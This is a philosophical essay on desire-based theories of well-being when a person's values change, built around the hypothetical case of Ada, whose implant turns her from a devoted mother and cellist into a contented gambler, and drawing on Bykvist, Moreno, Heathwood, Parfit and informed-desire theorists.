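Ada leads only one of her two alternative lives. But someone whose values change lives both before and after the change, and may ask whether things have got better for them. Suppose Ada spends twenty years devoted to her daughter and the cello, then receives the implant and gambles for twenty years. The same four numbers can represent her case if the columns now stand for the two periods. Before the implant, she scores her present years 6 and the gambling years, which she dreads, −8. Afterwards, she scores the gambling years 9 and the earlier years 1.

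Bykvist defends the diagonal view here too. On this view, a period is good for someone if she favours it during that period, so Ada is better off in the later period, by 9 to 6. He gives two main reasons for ignoring her attitudes towards other times. The first is based on resonance, because it would be odd to say that a period of life engages someone if it leaves her cold while she lives through it. The second is that people often have no attitudes towards distant parts of their lives. A child may be too young to understand adulthood, and the adult may have forgotten childhood, but we can still ask which period was better. If Ada had not known the implant was coming, the −8 would be missing from her grid, but we could still compare 6 with 9.

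Bykvist thinks that adding up rows or columns also fails for periods of a life. Suppose a person scores her early years −2 and her later years 2 when she is young, and −4 and 4 when she is old. Each row (the scores she gives at one age) adds up to zero, which suggests that her life never improved. If she instead scores the two periods −2 and −4 when young, and 2 and 4 when old, each column (the scores she gives one period) adds up to zero. In both cases she dislikes her life when young and likes it when old, so Bykvist holds that it got better.

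Bykvist still thinks that attitudes towards other times have some value. In one of his examples, someone who grows up in hardship longs for a fulfilling adulthood and eventually gets it. In another, which he takes from McKerlie, a young artist is too depressed to value her achievements but learns to appreciate them later. Bykvist thinks the satisfied attitude makes each of these lives better as a whole, although it doesn't make any particular period better.

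Ada's dread of the gambling years could count in the same way. Because what she dreaded happened, her life as a whole may be worse, even if those years are the best part of it. Bykvist leaves open how much weight such attitudes should have. He lists several factors that might matter, including how long a person held the attitude, how it arose, how closely connected she is to her earlier self, and whether its object is worth caring about. On his view, Ada can be better off after the implant than before it and still have a worse life because of it.

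### Moreno's two questions

Moreno distinguishes how well off someone is during a period from how good the period is for her, and argues that the diagonal view measures neither. How well off she is during a period depends on how well all the attitudes she holds at that time are satisfied, including those about other times, so we add up a row. How good the period is for her depends on all the attitudes she ever has towards it, so we add up a column. Moreno thinks this difference is real whatever we call it.

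With both sets of totals, Ada's grid looks like this:

| | Earlier period | Gambling period | How well off she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior values, held in the earlier period** | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| **Current values, held in the gambling period** | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **How good the period is for her** | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Ada is much better off after the implant than before it (10 versus −2), yet the gambling period is worse for her than the earlier one (1 versus 7). Each pair of scores adds up to 8, so both ways of assessing periods give the same total for her whole life. Moreno counts this as an advantage of her view.

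Moreno's main argument against the diagonal view concerns what it means to have an attitude towards another time. Someone who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. If she says that grapes in old age would be good, she probably means only that she would enjoy some now. She doesn't really care whether her older self eats grapes, and is happy to let her decide. In such cases only the diagonal numbers represent anything she cares about, and Moreno suspects that the diagonal view seems plausible because we have such cases in mind. But a young person may also genuinely object to something that will happen when she is old. Moreno sees no reason to ignore that objection when we ask how well the person's attitudes are satisfied in youth.

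Ada's dread is of the second kind. She thinks gambling would bore her now, but she also wants her daughter to have a devoted mother in twenty years, whatever her later self wants. If Moreno is right, the diagonal view is least plausible in just the cases where a person would have rejected her new values.

Moreno can also explain some of Bykvist's intuitions about lives that seem to improve. If each row adds up to zero, the person is equally well off in both periods, but the later period is better for her because its column has the higher total. If each column adds up to zero, the periods are equally good for her, but she is better off in the later one.

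But her view has a strange consequence of its own. Ada's total before the implant is −2, and it would still be −2 if she hated the idea of the implant but was happily playing the cello because she wrongly believed she would never get it. Moreno suggests that someone who wanted to comfort a friend when the friend was worst off should look for the period with the lowest row total. In Ada's case, that would mean comforting her while she was happily playing the cello. Bykvist avoids this result by holding that how well off someone is at a time depends only on what is true of her at that time, although he admits that not everyone accepts this constraint.

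The rise from −2 to 10 is also weak evidence about whether the implant benefited Ada, because the implant itself caused the −2. Suppose she had kept her values, continued the same life, and scored each period 6. Each row would then have totaled 12, and her whole life 24 instead of 8. On these assumptions, Moreno's method implies that the implant made Ada worse off both before and after she received it, even though she was better off after it than before.

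### Caring about one's own values

McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, describes three views about how people should choose when they know their values will change. Some philosophers think a person should be neutral between times and take both sets of values into account. Others think she should go by the values she has when she chooses, and others by those she will have at the time her choice affects. If someone had offered Ada the implant, the gambling life would have scored −8 by her values at that moment, against 6 for life without the implant. The scores would have been 9 against 6 by the values she would hold while living each life, and 1 against 7 with both sets of values added up.

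McKerlie criticises these views and Bykvist's own theory. In his reply, *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's 'Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time'* (2007), Bykvist agrees with most of McKerlie's points, including the case against relying only on present aims, and concedes some of the difficulties for his own theory.

Alex Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that any standard based on preferences will have serious drawbacks, because people also care about which preferences they have. He distinguishes limited preferences, which concern a person's situation while her values stay fixed, from extended preferences, which also cover what values she has. If a hedonist who loves fish comes to prefer steak, only her limited preferences have changed. She still judges every meal by the pleasure it gives her, so we can use that standard both before and after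 the change. The difficulty arises when a person's extended preferences change.

Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who might become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve measures Paul's present preferences on a scale from 0, for being a struggling artist with a banker's values, to 1, for being a successful artist who loves art. These are the outcomes Paul ranks lowest and highest. Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He scores the banker's life only 0.3, even though he knows he would enjoy it, because he doesn't want to become someone who sees nothing in art. After becoming a banker, he would score that life 1.

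If we judge each life by the values Paul has while living it, as the diagonal view does, becoming a banker takes him from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores Paul's present interest in what kind of person he becomes. Helping him keep his love of art would count for less than helping him lose it, as long as a banker's values were easier to satisfy. If we judge both lives by Paul's present values, the change takes him from 0.8 to 0.3. But then we would still judge him by an artist's values after he had given them up, and we would count turning him back into an artist as a benefit even though he no longer wanted that.

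A compromise that weights each set of values by the number of years Paul holds it does not escape these problems. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, evening classes that revived his taste for art would count as good for him, although he now sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve thinks the interest in keeping one's values is central to most people's lives. Loving a partner involves wanting to go on loving them, and taking steps to do so if the feeling weakens. A person who would happily swap her commitments for any that were easier to satisfy would not really be committed to anything. The same holds for Ada. She dreads the gambling life partly because she would stop caring about her daughter, and knowing that she would later be content would not reassure her.

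Voorhoeve confines his argument to changes caused by ordinary influences, such as friends or the passage of time. He sets aside changes caused by coercion, oppression, unduly limited circumstances or the subversion of someone's mental capacities. In those cases, he says, we might have reason to discount a person's later view of her own welfare and keep judging it by her earlier preferences. Ada's implant seems to belong with these exceptions, and if her earlier preferences do set the standard, the gambling life scores −8. But removing her current values from the diagonal view would make that life neutral at worst. To call it very bad for her, we need both a reason to distrust her current values and a reason to give authority to values she no longer holds.

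## Values that are easy to satisfy

If Ada's well-being depends only on how far she gets what she wants, it can be raised either by changing the world to suit her values or by changing her values to suit the world. The implant did the second. A daughter may fall ill and a cellist may fail to master a hard passage, but Ada can play the slot machines whenever she likes. If satisfaction counts no matter what a person wants, it is hard to see why changing her values is a bad way to benefit her.

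### The desire machine

In *The desire machine*, published in *Analysis*, Forrester (2024) imagines an extreme case in which minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Afterwards nothing frustrates her, and her experience of the world is uniformly positive. She also loses any motivation to change things and sinks into lethargy. Forrester thinks the surgery clearly would not be good for her.

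The desire machine is modelled on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever experiences a person wants. Most people think plugging in to the experience machine would not be good for them, which is a problem for hedonists. Desire theorists can answer, as Harsanyi does, that people want the real thing and not an illusion. They cannot say this about the desire machine, because the person really does get everything she wants.

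Forrester arrives at the machine through a dilemma. One option is to judge a change of desires by the desires the person has beforehand. People tend to bring about what they want, so someone who loses a desire becomes less likely to get what she wanted, and her old desires count that against the change. By this standard, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including growing up, since a child who wants to be an astronaut should have kept that desire.

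Suppose instead that we judge the change by the desires she will have afterwards. If she could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, each choice seems right by the desire it would give her. Woodworking then seems the better choice because it is much easier to achieve. But if easier desires are better, desires that the world already satisfies are best, and she should enter the machine. Forrester notes that Bykvist's diagonal view is similar, although it depends on how strongly a person wants the life she leads, not on how easily she can get it.

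Judging by the old desires is less absurd than Forrester suggests. Many desires, like the love of grapes in Moreno's example, apply only while the person has them, so even by her old desires she loses nothing if they fade. Ada's wish for her daughter to go on having a devoted mother would still apply if Ada lost it. But a teenager may be just as determined never to settle down, and most people would be glad to see that ambition go. If we judge by the old desires, we have to treat the two losses alike.

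Judging by the new desires can't avoid the problem in a similar way. By Ada's current values, the implant took her from 1 to 9. A surgeon could instead have made her want whatever happened, and her desires would then be satisfied even without the slot machines.

### Parfit's addictive drug

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the simplest theory on which all satisfaction counts. Each satisfied desire adds its intensity to the person's well-being, each frustrated desire subtracts its intensity, and the value of a life is the sum. The person must also still have the desire when she gets its object, a requirement Heathwood calls concurrence. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, after losing interest, gains nothing.

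Parfit called theories that add up desires in this way "summative", and he argued against them with an example in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfill it within an hour. You have an ample supply of the drug. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before. You did not want to become an addict and you always regret it, but less strongly than you want each injection.

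Suppose you are addicted to a drug, and each day you satisfy one craving, which adds 5 to your well-being, and feel regret, which subtracts 2. Each day of addiction then adds 3 to your well-being, and ten years add 10,950. Parfit found it implausible that the drug would benefit you at all.

His solution was to judge by global preferences, which are preferences about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. An addict may prefer a life without the drug even though that life contains a smaller total of satisfied desires. If her global preference is the standard, the injections have not benefited her.

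Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, doubts that either method works in general. He imagines someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto herself. She most prefers the outcome in which she dies, so going by her global preference brings back the problem of self-sacrifice. Adding up desires avoids that problem but brings back the problem of the drug.

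Parfit's solution has a further limit, which matters more for Ada. It works for the addict because the drug doesn't change her opinion of her life as a whole. It also works in the variant where Ada hates gambling, since she scores the gambling life −5 and the unchanged life 2, and so prefers the unchanged life overall. In the original case, the implant has changed her global preference too. The numbers in her grid already represent attitudes towards whole lives, and she now prefers the gambling life by 9 to 1. We could use her earlier global preference, 6 against −8, but Parfit's distinction gives us no reason to choose the earlier one.

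### New desires that add nothing

Another response denies that a person gains anything by acquiring a new desire and satisfying it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended this view, known as antifrustrationism, in 1998. He held that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, so only frustrated preferences affect how good things are. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports such a view on the grounds that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it.

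Fehige's view handles Parfit's drug well. The daily cravings now count 0 and the regret still counts −2, so the addict is worse off. But the view still implies that the desire machine makes people better off. On this view, no life can be better than one without frustration. The surgery removes every frustration, while any ordinary life contains some disappointments, so life after the surgery is better. A person who wanted nothing at all would be as well off as someone who had the surgery.

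Whether the view counts against Ada's implant depends on how it treats the desires she has lost. Heathwood discusses a case that persuaded the philosopher Richard Brandt to give up desire theories. In Heathwood's version, he has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but his tastes change a week before. Under the concurrence requirement, playing rock and roll at the party would satisfy none of his desires, no matter how long he had wanted it.

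That seems right for a party, but under the same rule, the implant did not frustrate Ada's wishes for her daughter's future, because it ended them first. Her years at the machines contain no frustration, whereas in the unchanged life she would have been frustrated by her daughter's illnesses and her own wrong notes. Fehige's view therefore favours the gambling life unless we also count the frustration of desires that Ada no longer has.

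### Coherence with existing desires

A desire theorist could instead say that some changes of desire are irrational, however much satisfaction they bring. On the version Forrester examines, a change is rational if and only if it makes the person's desires more coherent. People with coherent desires do not want both a thing and its opposite, or anything they know to be impossible. They want the means to their ends, and they have no desires they want to be rid of. Someone who makes her desires more coherent starts from the ones she has and adjusts them gradually. The desires the machine produces may fit together perfectly, but they do not develop from her earlier ones.

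One of Forrester's three objections is that nothing outside the person's desires guides the process. When people try to make their beliefs coherent, they keep observing new things that the beliefs have to fit. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposed that people's judgments about how good a life is, based on having lived it, could take the place of observation. But someone in the desire machine would judge her life to be excellent, and each person has only one such judgment to go on.

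Coherence also gives the wrong results in ordinary cases. Forrester's present desires are not a coherent extension of those he had at five, yet he did nothing irrational in growing up. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent but would be better off with some. And Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. A defender might reply that each small step from childhood to adulthood was coherent, but a slow corruption could pass that test too.

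Forrester's remaining objection, the most important one for Ada, is that even if coherence shows that a person should not enter the machine, it does not show that her life would go worse inside, where more of her desires are satisfied. Forrester asks what could make it imprudent to do something that would leave her better off. The coherence requirement might rule out Ada's implant, but it does not change the 9 in her grid. It even counts in favour of her new values, because a woman who wants only to gamble has no conflicting desires, while a mother who also plays the cello may have to choose between the two every evening.

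Forrester's solution is to give more weight to satisfied desires that are more fitting, which means judging a person's desires by a standard that does not come from those desires.

### Getting what one wants or changing it

Dorsey also argued that achieving a goal and getting rid of it are not equally prudent. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules quotes Dorsey's example of Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last remaining tests, which she would pass, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to stay a pilot on Earth. Either way she will get what she wants, and the pill is less work. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent because Faith owes it to herself to become an astronaut.

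Many people will agree, partly because Faith's goal is within reach. If she had failed the medical, the pill might look sensible. Nothing prevented Ada from having the life she wanted either, so if someone had offered her the implant, Dorsey's argument would explain why she should refuse. But he thinks becoming an astronaut would benefit Faith because she now has a stable preference for it. Ada now has an equally stable preference for gambling, so the same reasoning seems to imply that more gambling would benefit her.

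### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined taking such a pill. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television.

St. Jules changes the example so that the pill leaves Arneson wanting only to learn more about the world, and he abandons Sam, his friends and his career. The change removes any suspicion that the problem is his low tastes. Arneson would have been happy without the pill, but with it he does better on every measure based on his own attitudes, and he is not deceiving himself about anything.

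St. Jules thinks that if Arneson would rather honour his attachments, the pill is worse for him, however much satisfaction it brings. If he cared more about satisfaction itself than about Sam, taking the pill might be fine. The philosopher John Rawls called people who would give up any attachment for a more satisfying life "bare persons". Most people are not like that. Someone who loves Sam does not regard Sam as a source of satisfaction to be exchanged for a better one.

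Arneson will have the new desires only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses, he doesn't neglect anything he will later want. His refusal is therefore unlike a young man's failure to save for old age, because the young man will grow old and need money whatever he decides now.

Another response is that the pill would benefit Arneson but that it is wrong to change people's desires without their consent. St. Jules objects that this rule would forbid us to do what is better for them. Saying that the two sets of attitudes are too different to compare does not solve the problem either. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules replies that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident.

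St. Jules would instead measure Arneson's loss by his original attitudes, and would not let satisfactions that the pill makes possible outweigh it. This is a "preference-affecting" view, which favours satisfying people's preferences but is neutral about giving them new preferences to satisfy. One version counts only the preferences that exist at the time of the choice, while another counts only those that exist whatever we choose.

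On both versions, the implant was bad for Ada, because at the time she had only her prior values and would come to love gambling only if she had the operation. By the same reasoning, removing the implant now would be bad for her. These verdicts match the choices she would make, but we still don't know how well off she is. St. Jules is drawn to a version based on the preferences people actually have. Since Ada has actually held both sets of values, we would still need to know how to weigh them against each other.

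### Heathwood's defence of actual desires

These repairs all assume that a simple desire theory gives wrong results. Heathwood argues that its results are often correct, even for desires that critics call defective. One of his examples is a man who watches late-night advertisements until he wants a vacuum device for cutting hair more than anything else. Such desires usually vanish once the device arrives, in which case concurrence implies that getting it did him no good. But if he stays pleased with it, Heathwood thinks it has benefited him, because an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective.

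Heathwood treats brainwashing the same way. People may say that a brainwashed man does not really want what he now pursues, or that the desire conflicts with his true self. Heathwood thinks this makes sense only if it means that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires. Satisfying it would then frustrate those other desires and could leave him worse off overall.

Oddly, this means that the more thoroughly the implant corrupts Ada's values, the less reason Heathwood has to call her worse off. If it had left her love for her daughter intact, her gambling would frustrate that love every day, and he could say that the implant had harmed her. But it removed that love completely, so her gambling conflicts with nothing she values.

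Heathwood would explain our dismay differently. Rawls imagined a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. Heathwood thinks this man can be well off, and that we could harm him by stopping him. The man's life lacks excellence, but we measure excellence separately from well-being, as we do virtue, dignity and achievement. We want the people we love to have these things too, so Ada's friends could be right to wish her a different life even if gambling is good for her.

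We can test this explanation by reversing Ada's case. Suppose an implant turns a contented gambler, who would have refused it, into a devoted mother and cellist. Fewer people would mourn that change, which suggests that Heathwood is right about much of the reaction to Ada. But St. Jules's version of Arneson's pill is harder for Heathwood to explain. A life of learning need not rank far below Arneson's old life in excellence or dignity, yet losing Sam still seems bad for Arneson. Heathwood could say that abandoning a spouse is a failure of virtue, which would explain why the pill is wrong. But people who love someone also think that losing that love would be bad for them.

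Heathwood argues that defective desires do not refute the simple theory, though he thinks it is probably false because of cases like Parfit's stranger on the train, whose recovery Parfit never hears about.

### Genuine attraction

In his later paper, Heathwood does exclude some desires. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing to go for a walk after a morning's work when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. He visits the man instead, with a sinking heart. He chose the visit freely, so in one sense he must have wanted it more than the walk, but in another sense he did not want to go at all.

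Heathwood distinguishes two kinds of desire. The first, behavioural desire, is a disposition to try to bring something about, and its strength depends on what the person would choose. The second is genuine attraction. A person is genuinely attracted to something when it appeals to her and she tends to view it with pleasure or enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. If he is right, a utility function based on a person's choices does not measure how well off she is, because people often choose things that hold little appeal for them.

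The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on every radio he saw, and Heathwood suspects that Parfit's addict is similar. If she takes her injection each morning with no enthusiasm, satisfying the craving does her no good. If she is genuinely attracted to the drug or its effects, Heathwood accepts that it benefits her. Since Parfit stipulates that there are no bad side effects, giving her the drug would be like introducing her to a new hobby. Heathwood applies the same test to a being that plays chess as IBM's Deep Blue did, with no interest in the result, and concludes that winning would not benefit it.

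Whether Ada's craving passes depends on how she feels about gambling. Bykvist counts being drawn to something in action as one way of favouring it, so her 9 could come entirely from what she does. Imagine that she feeds the machines all day but takes no pleasure in winning and does not mind losing. On Heathwood's theory, gambling then adds nothing to her well-being. If she is attracted to nothing else, her life scores 0, compared with 6 for the unchanged life. If instead she wakes up eager to play and is delighted by every win, her craving passes the test and her life still scores 9. She could make exactly the same choices in both cases, so her choices alone cannot tell us which score is right.

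The test also applies to Ada's prior values. Devoted mothers do many things for their children out of duty, with as little enthusiasm as Gosling had for his visit. Heathwood counts a mother's concern for her child when she truly cares about the result, but not when she acts on principle alone. If 2 of the 6 points for the unchanged life came from things Ada did only out of duty, its score would fall to 4.

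Heathwood's comparison with a hobby fits Parfit's addict better than Ada, because the addict spends the rest of her day as before, whereas Ada has given up everything else. He counts lost opportunities among the usual harms of addiction, but on a desire theory Ada's loss is the satisfaction she would have had in the unchanged life. If the numbers measure genuine attraction on a common scale, that is at most 6, and the eager Ada gets 9. Heathwood's restriction excludes cravings that people act on without enthusiasm, but it still counts the enthusiasm of the patient in the desire machine, whose surgery makes her glad of everything that happens.

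## What the agent would want if better informed

People often stop wanting something when they learn more about it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that, however thirsty he was, he would not want to drink from a glass once he learned it held poison. His wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he found out lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In such cases, the information seems to have improved his desires. Many desire theorists therefore hold that well-being depends on what people would want if they were better informed. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, called this the apparent consensus among desire theorists.

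The two rows of Ada's grid show what she wants before and after the implant, including any mistakes she makes. If the rows differed only because of those mistakes, better information would remove the difference, and we would not have to choose between them.

### How the procedure works

We start with an agent's actual desires, correct her beliefs and reasoning, and see what she then wants. These idealised preferences determine what is good for her. The correction can add desires as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it, which suggests that eating some would benefit him. On these theories, his informed desire makes pineapple good for him and is not just evidence that it is.

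Henry Sidgwick gave an early version in *The Methods of Ethics*. He supposed that the person has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what she wants. Ada would have to know how many hours a day she would spend at the machines and also feel in advance what those hours would be like. Heathwood notes that Sidgwick did not accept the theory in the end, although it later inspired John Rawls.

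In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt used a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy to specify what a person would want if better informed. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, such as when she feels tempted. Nobody may praise her, threaten her or tell her what is worth wanting, because only facts and logic should influence the result. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it.

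David Lewis thought that something is valuable if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel points out that Lewis does not require the idealised agent to know every truth, since many truths would not help her see what an option would be like. Lewis was writing about value in general, but we can apply the same test to a person's well-being.

These versions can recommend things that are useless to the person as she is. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, suspected that he would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but saw no benefit in being served some before he had acquired the taste. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want or get. Griffin's informed self could advise him not to have the caviar.

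Yudkowsky applied the idea to artificial agents in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act where those wishes agree. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should give him box B. Asking what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were goes further, because it lets their wishes about themselves direct the correction. Before the implant, Ada might have wished to be a more patient mother, but now she might wish that she needed less sleep so that she could play longer.

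### Ada from two starting points

Suppose we run the procedure on Ada before the implant. She dreads the gambling life partly because she expects to be miserable in it, but she now learns that she would enjoy it. Her score for it rises from −8 to −6. She also learns that she will never play the cello as well as she hopes, so her score for the unchanged life falls from 6 to 5.

Then we run it again, starting from the values she has now. She learns that the machines' near misses are a trick of their design, which spoils some of the fun, and the gambling life falls from 9 to 8. The odds make no difference, because she doesn't play to win money. She also gets a vivid picture of her daughter's loneliness and of her own earlier happiness. It makes her a little curious about the unchanged life, which rises from 1 to 2. These changes are invented, but they give a grid of idealised preferences to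 compare with the original one:

| | Unchanged life | Gambling life |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting from prior values** | 5 | −6 |
| **Starting from current values** | 2 | 8 |

Both versions of Ada now know the same facts and reason equally well, but they still disagree. To reverse her original preferences, the corrections would have had to close a gap of 14 points in the top row or 8 in the bottom one. Corrections can reverse a preference when the desire depends on a mistake. The mother who gambles to pay for her daughter's schooling will stop once she learns the odds, but only because her terminal values never changed.

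Bykvist argues that what people would want with full information and flawless reasoning about means still depends on the psychology they start with. Anyone who expects people to end up wanting the same things has to show that even the most drastic change of personality would make no difference. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains why complete knowledge is unlikely to ensure this. If we can't learn what to want for its own sake from what we know of the world so far, we won't learn it from the rest either.

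So we have to decide whether to start from Ada's prior values or her current ones, which is the question we hoped to avoid. Railton's advisor does not help us decide, because an advisor who developed from the devoted mother would want the gambling Ada to have the implant removed, while one who developed from the gambler would want her to keep it. Letting the informed version of each Ada score only the life she leads gives 5 for the unchanged life and 8 for the gambling life, but this is the diagonal view with better-informed numbers, and comparing the two scores still requires a common scale.

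### Ideals and forced agreement

A defender might say that the two runs left out important facts about how Ada's attitudes would change, and that each version of her should take these into account. Bykvist considers a bachelor who wants to marry but learns that if he married, he would not favour being married. He may well see no point in marrying, and lose the desire.

The reply works if his desire is conditional on its own persistence, meaning that he wants to be married only if he would still want it then. Bykvist suspects that many people now think of marriage in this way. But a man who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not he would still want to be. Bykvist thinks this is typical of ideals. For example, he now wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares.

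Ada's prior values probably include both kinds of desire. In the top row, her two lives still differ by 11 points. Suppose 4 of those points concern the cello, which she wants to play only as long as she loves playing. Those 4 points disappear once she considers that the implant would end that love. The other 7 concern her daughter, and they remain because Ada dreads losing her love for her daughter, so the informed Ada still prefers the unchanged life.

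Her current values, unlike her prior ones, might not be ideals. If she wants to gamble only for as long as she feels like it, she has no objection to a life in which she would feel like doing something else. She would then be neutral between the two lives, and only her prior values would favour one of them, so better information would resolve the conflict in favour of the unchanged life. But if the implant convinced her that gambling is the finest thing a person can do, her new values are ideals too, and the disagreement remains.

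We could instead define idealised preferences so that every version of a person must have the same ones. Bykvist imagines a theorist who defines them as the preferences we would have if we knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. Both versions of Ada would then agree, and if a loving relationship with a child is more desirable than endless gambling, they would prefer the unchanged life. But her desires would then play no part in determining what is good for her. Her good would be whatever is objectively desirable in her life, and her idealised preferences, which Bykvist calls an "idle wheel", would match it by definition. They could not even settle a choice between two equally desirable careers, because her idealised self would be indifferent between them.

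The agent's desires therefore matter only if the procedure allows for disagreement. A theorist who believes that the unchanged life is objectively better can say so without asking what Ada would want.

### Whether Brandt's treatment would remove the new desire

Brandt's version might seem more promising because it is designed to remove some desires. He thought that people acquire many desires by association, and that some of these weaken when a person repeatedly thinks about the relevant facts. Someone who went hungry as a child may hoard food all her life, but might lose the urge if she reminded herself often and vividly enough that the shops are full. Brandt was also suspicious of desires that come from false beliefs, untypical experiences or attitudes that children pick up from the people around them.

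The treatment's effect on Ada depends on how the implant works. It may have acted only once, by linking the sound of the machines to a burst of pleasure that no longer comes. In that case, her desire may fade if she keeps hearing the sound without the pleasure and keeps reminding herself where the link came from. Brandt would then call the desire irrational. But if the implant renews the desire every morning, or if she really enjoys every game, what she learns may not weaken it. Brandt accepted that a desire is not irrational if it resists extinction, since facts and logic have influenced it as much as they can.

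Oddly, Ada's craving would fail Brandt's test if the device were crude and left the craving fragile, but would pass if the device altered her brain more thoroughly. This is because the test measures how firmly a desire is fixed, and corruption can fix a desire as firmly as love does.

Even if the treatment worked, it might not restore Ada's prior values. Vivid thoughts of her daughter might produce new affection, but only if her brain could still respond to them. Otherwise she would want very little, and we could not use her idealised preferences to judge either life. The treatment could also weaken values that nobody had corrupted. If Ada took up the cello as a child only because her father admired musicians, repeatedly reflecting on that fact might have ended her love of the cello long before the implant.

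### What an advisor would have to know and want

So far we have assumed that Ada can know what both lives are like. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Rosati, Loeb and Sobel doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to her. Sobel used the example of a first kiss. Someone could not compare all the first kisses she might have had by trying them, because she would not experience the later ones as someone who had never kissed anyone.

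Rosati argued that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, and that no one can have all the characters she would need in order to know what each of her possible lives is like. Ada's case is an extreme example. To know what it is like to gamble without a thought for her daughter, she would have to stop caring about her daughter. If she then recovered her prior values, she would remember those evenings with horror, although she felt none at the time. An advisor with Ada's current values would remember the daughter's birthdays as hours away from the machines.

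In earlier work, Sobel considered letting the advisor live each life in turn, with her memory wiped in between, and then giving her all the memories back at once. But she must have some character when she receives them, and that character will affect how she sees each life. In Ada's case, we would have to decide whether it should include love for her daughter.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes two related doubts about a fully informed advisor. Loeb thought that a person's fully informed counterpart would be so different from them that it is hard to see why the counterpart's wishes should matter to their good. Rosati doubted that people would recognise their counterparts' judgments as authoritative.

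These objections are strongest against theories that require complete knowledge of every possible life. People do make rough comparisons between lives they have not led, and Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available. But rough comparisons are easier when the person's main concerns are the same in each life. For example, a cellist can imagine being a pianist much better than she can imagine not loving her child.

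Velleman raised a different problem in his criticism of Brandt. We can represent the same fact in many ways, and what a person wants after learning it may depend on how it was represented. Ada could find out about her daughter's loneliness from a photograph, a letter or a count of unanswered calls. All three might be accurate, but the photograph might move her when the count would not. Even if we give her all three, their order and emphasis may affect what she wants.

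Sidgwick's forecast limits the choice of how to represent the facts, since the best way to represent an experience is presumably whatever comes closest to having it. But Ada would hardly notice her daughter's loneliness while leading the gambling life, so even a perfect forecast of her own experiences would leave it out. Her prior values concern her daughter's life as well as her own, so we would still have to decide how to represent the facts about her daughter's life.

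An advisor also needs to wish Ada well. Heathwood points out that a well-informed and cultivated advisor might despise her ignorant actual self and want bad things to happen to her. An advisor with Ada's prior values might feel this way about the gambler who neglects her child. She might also want Ada to give all of Ada's money to her daughter, for the daughter's sake. Richard Arneson considered requiring that the advisor aim only at Ada's well-being. Heathwood objects that this makes the theory circular, because it would then define Ada's well-being as whatever an advisor aiming only at Ada's well-being would want for her.

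### Enoch's question

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone who thinks that attitudes determine what is good should want to correct those attitudes first. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument, which begins with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. But if the reading on your watch determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to correct Ada's desires if they are supposed to detect an independent fact about her good, but desire theorists deny that there is such a fact.

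Enoch concludes that they face a dilemma. If they count actual desires, they keep to the spirit of their theory but get implausible results. If they count informed desires, the results improve, but he thinks the only good reasons for the change assume that some things are good for people independently of their desires. He does not think better results are reason enough, because many other theories could be invented to give the same ones. In Ada's case, someone convinced that the unchanged life is better for her could keep adding conditions to the procedure until her current values supported that life.

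Lewis defended idealisation on the ground that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that we do this because we ordinarily assume there is an independent truth to discover. He allows that theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value are in a better position, and Sobel notes that many prominent defenders of informed-desire theories have done so.

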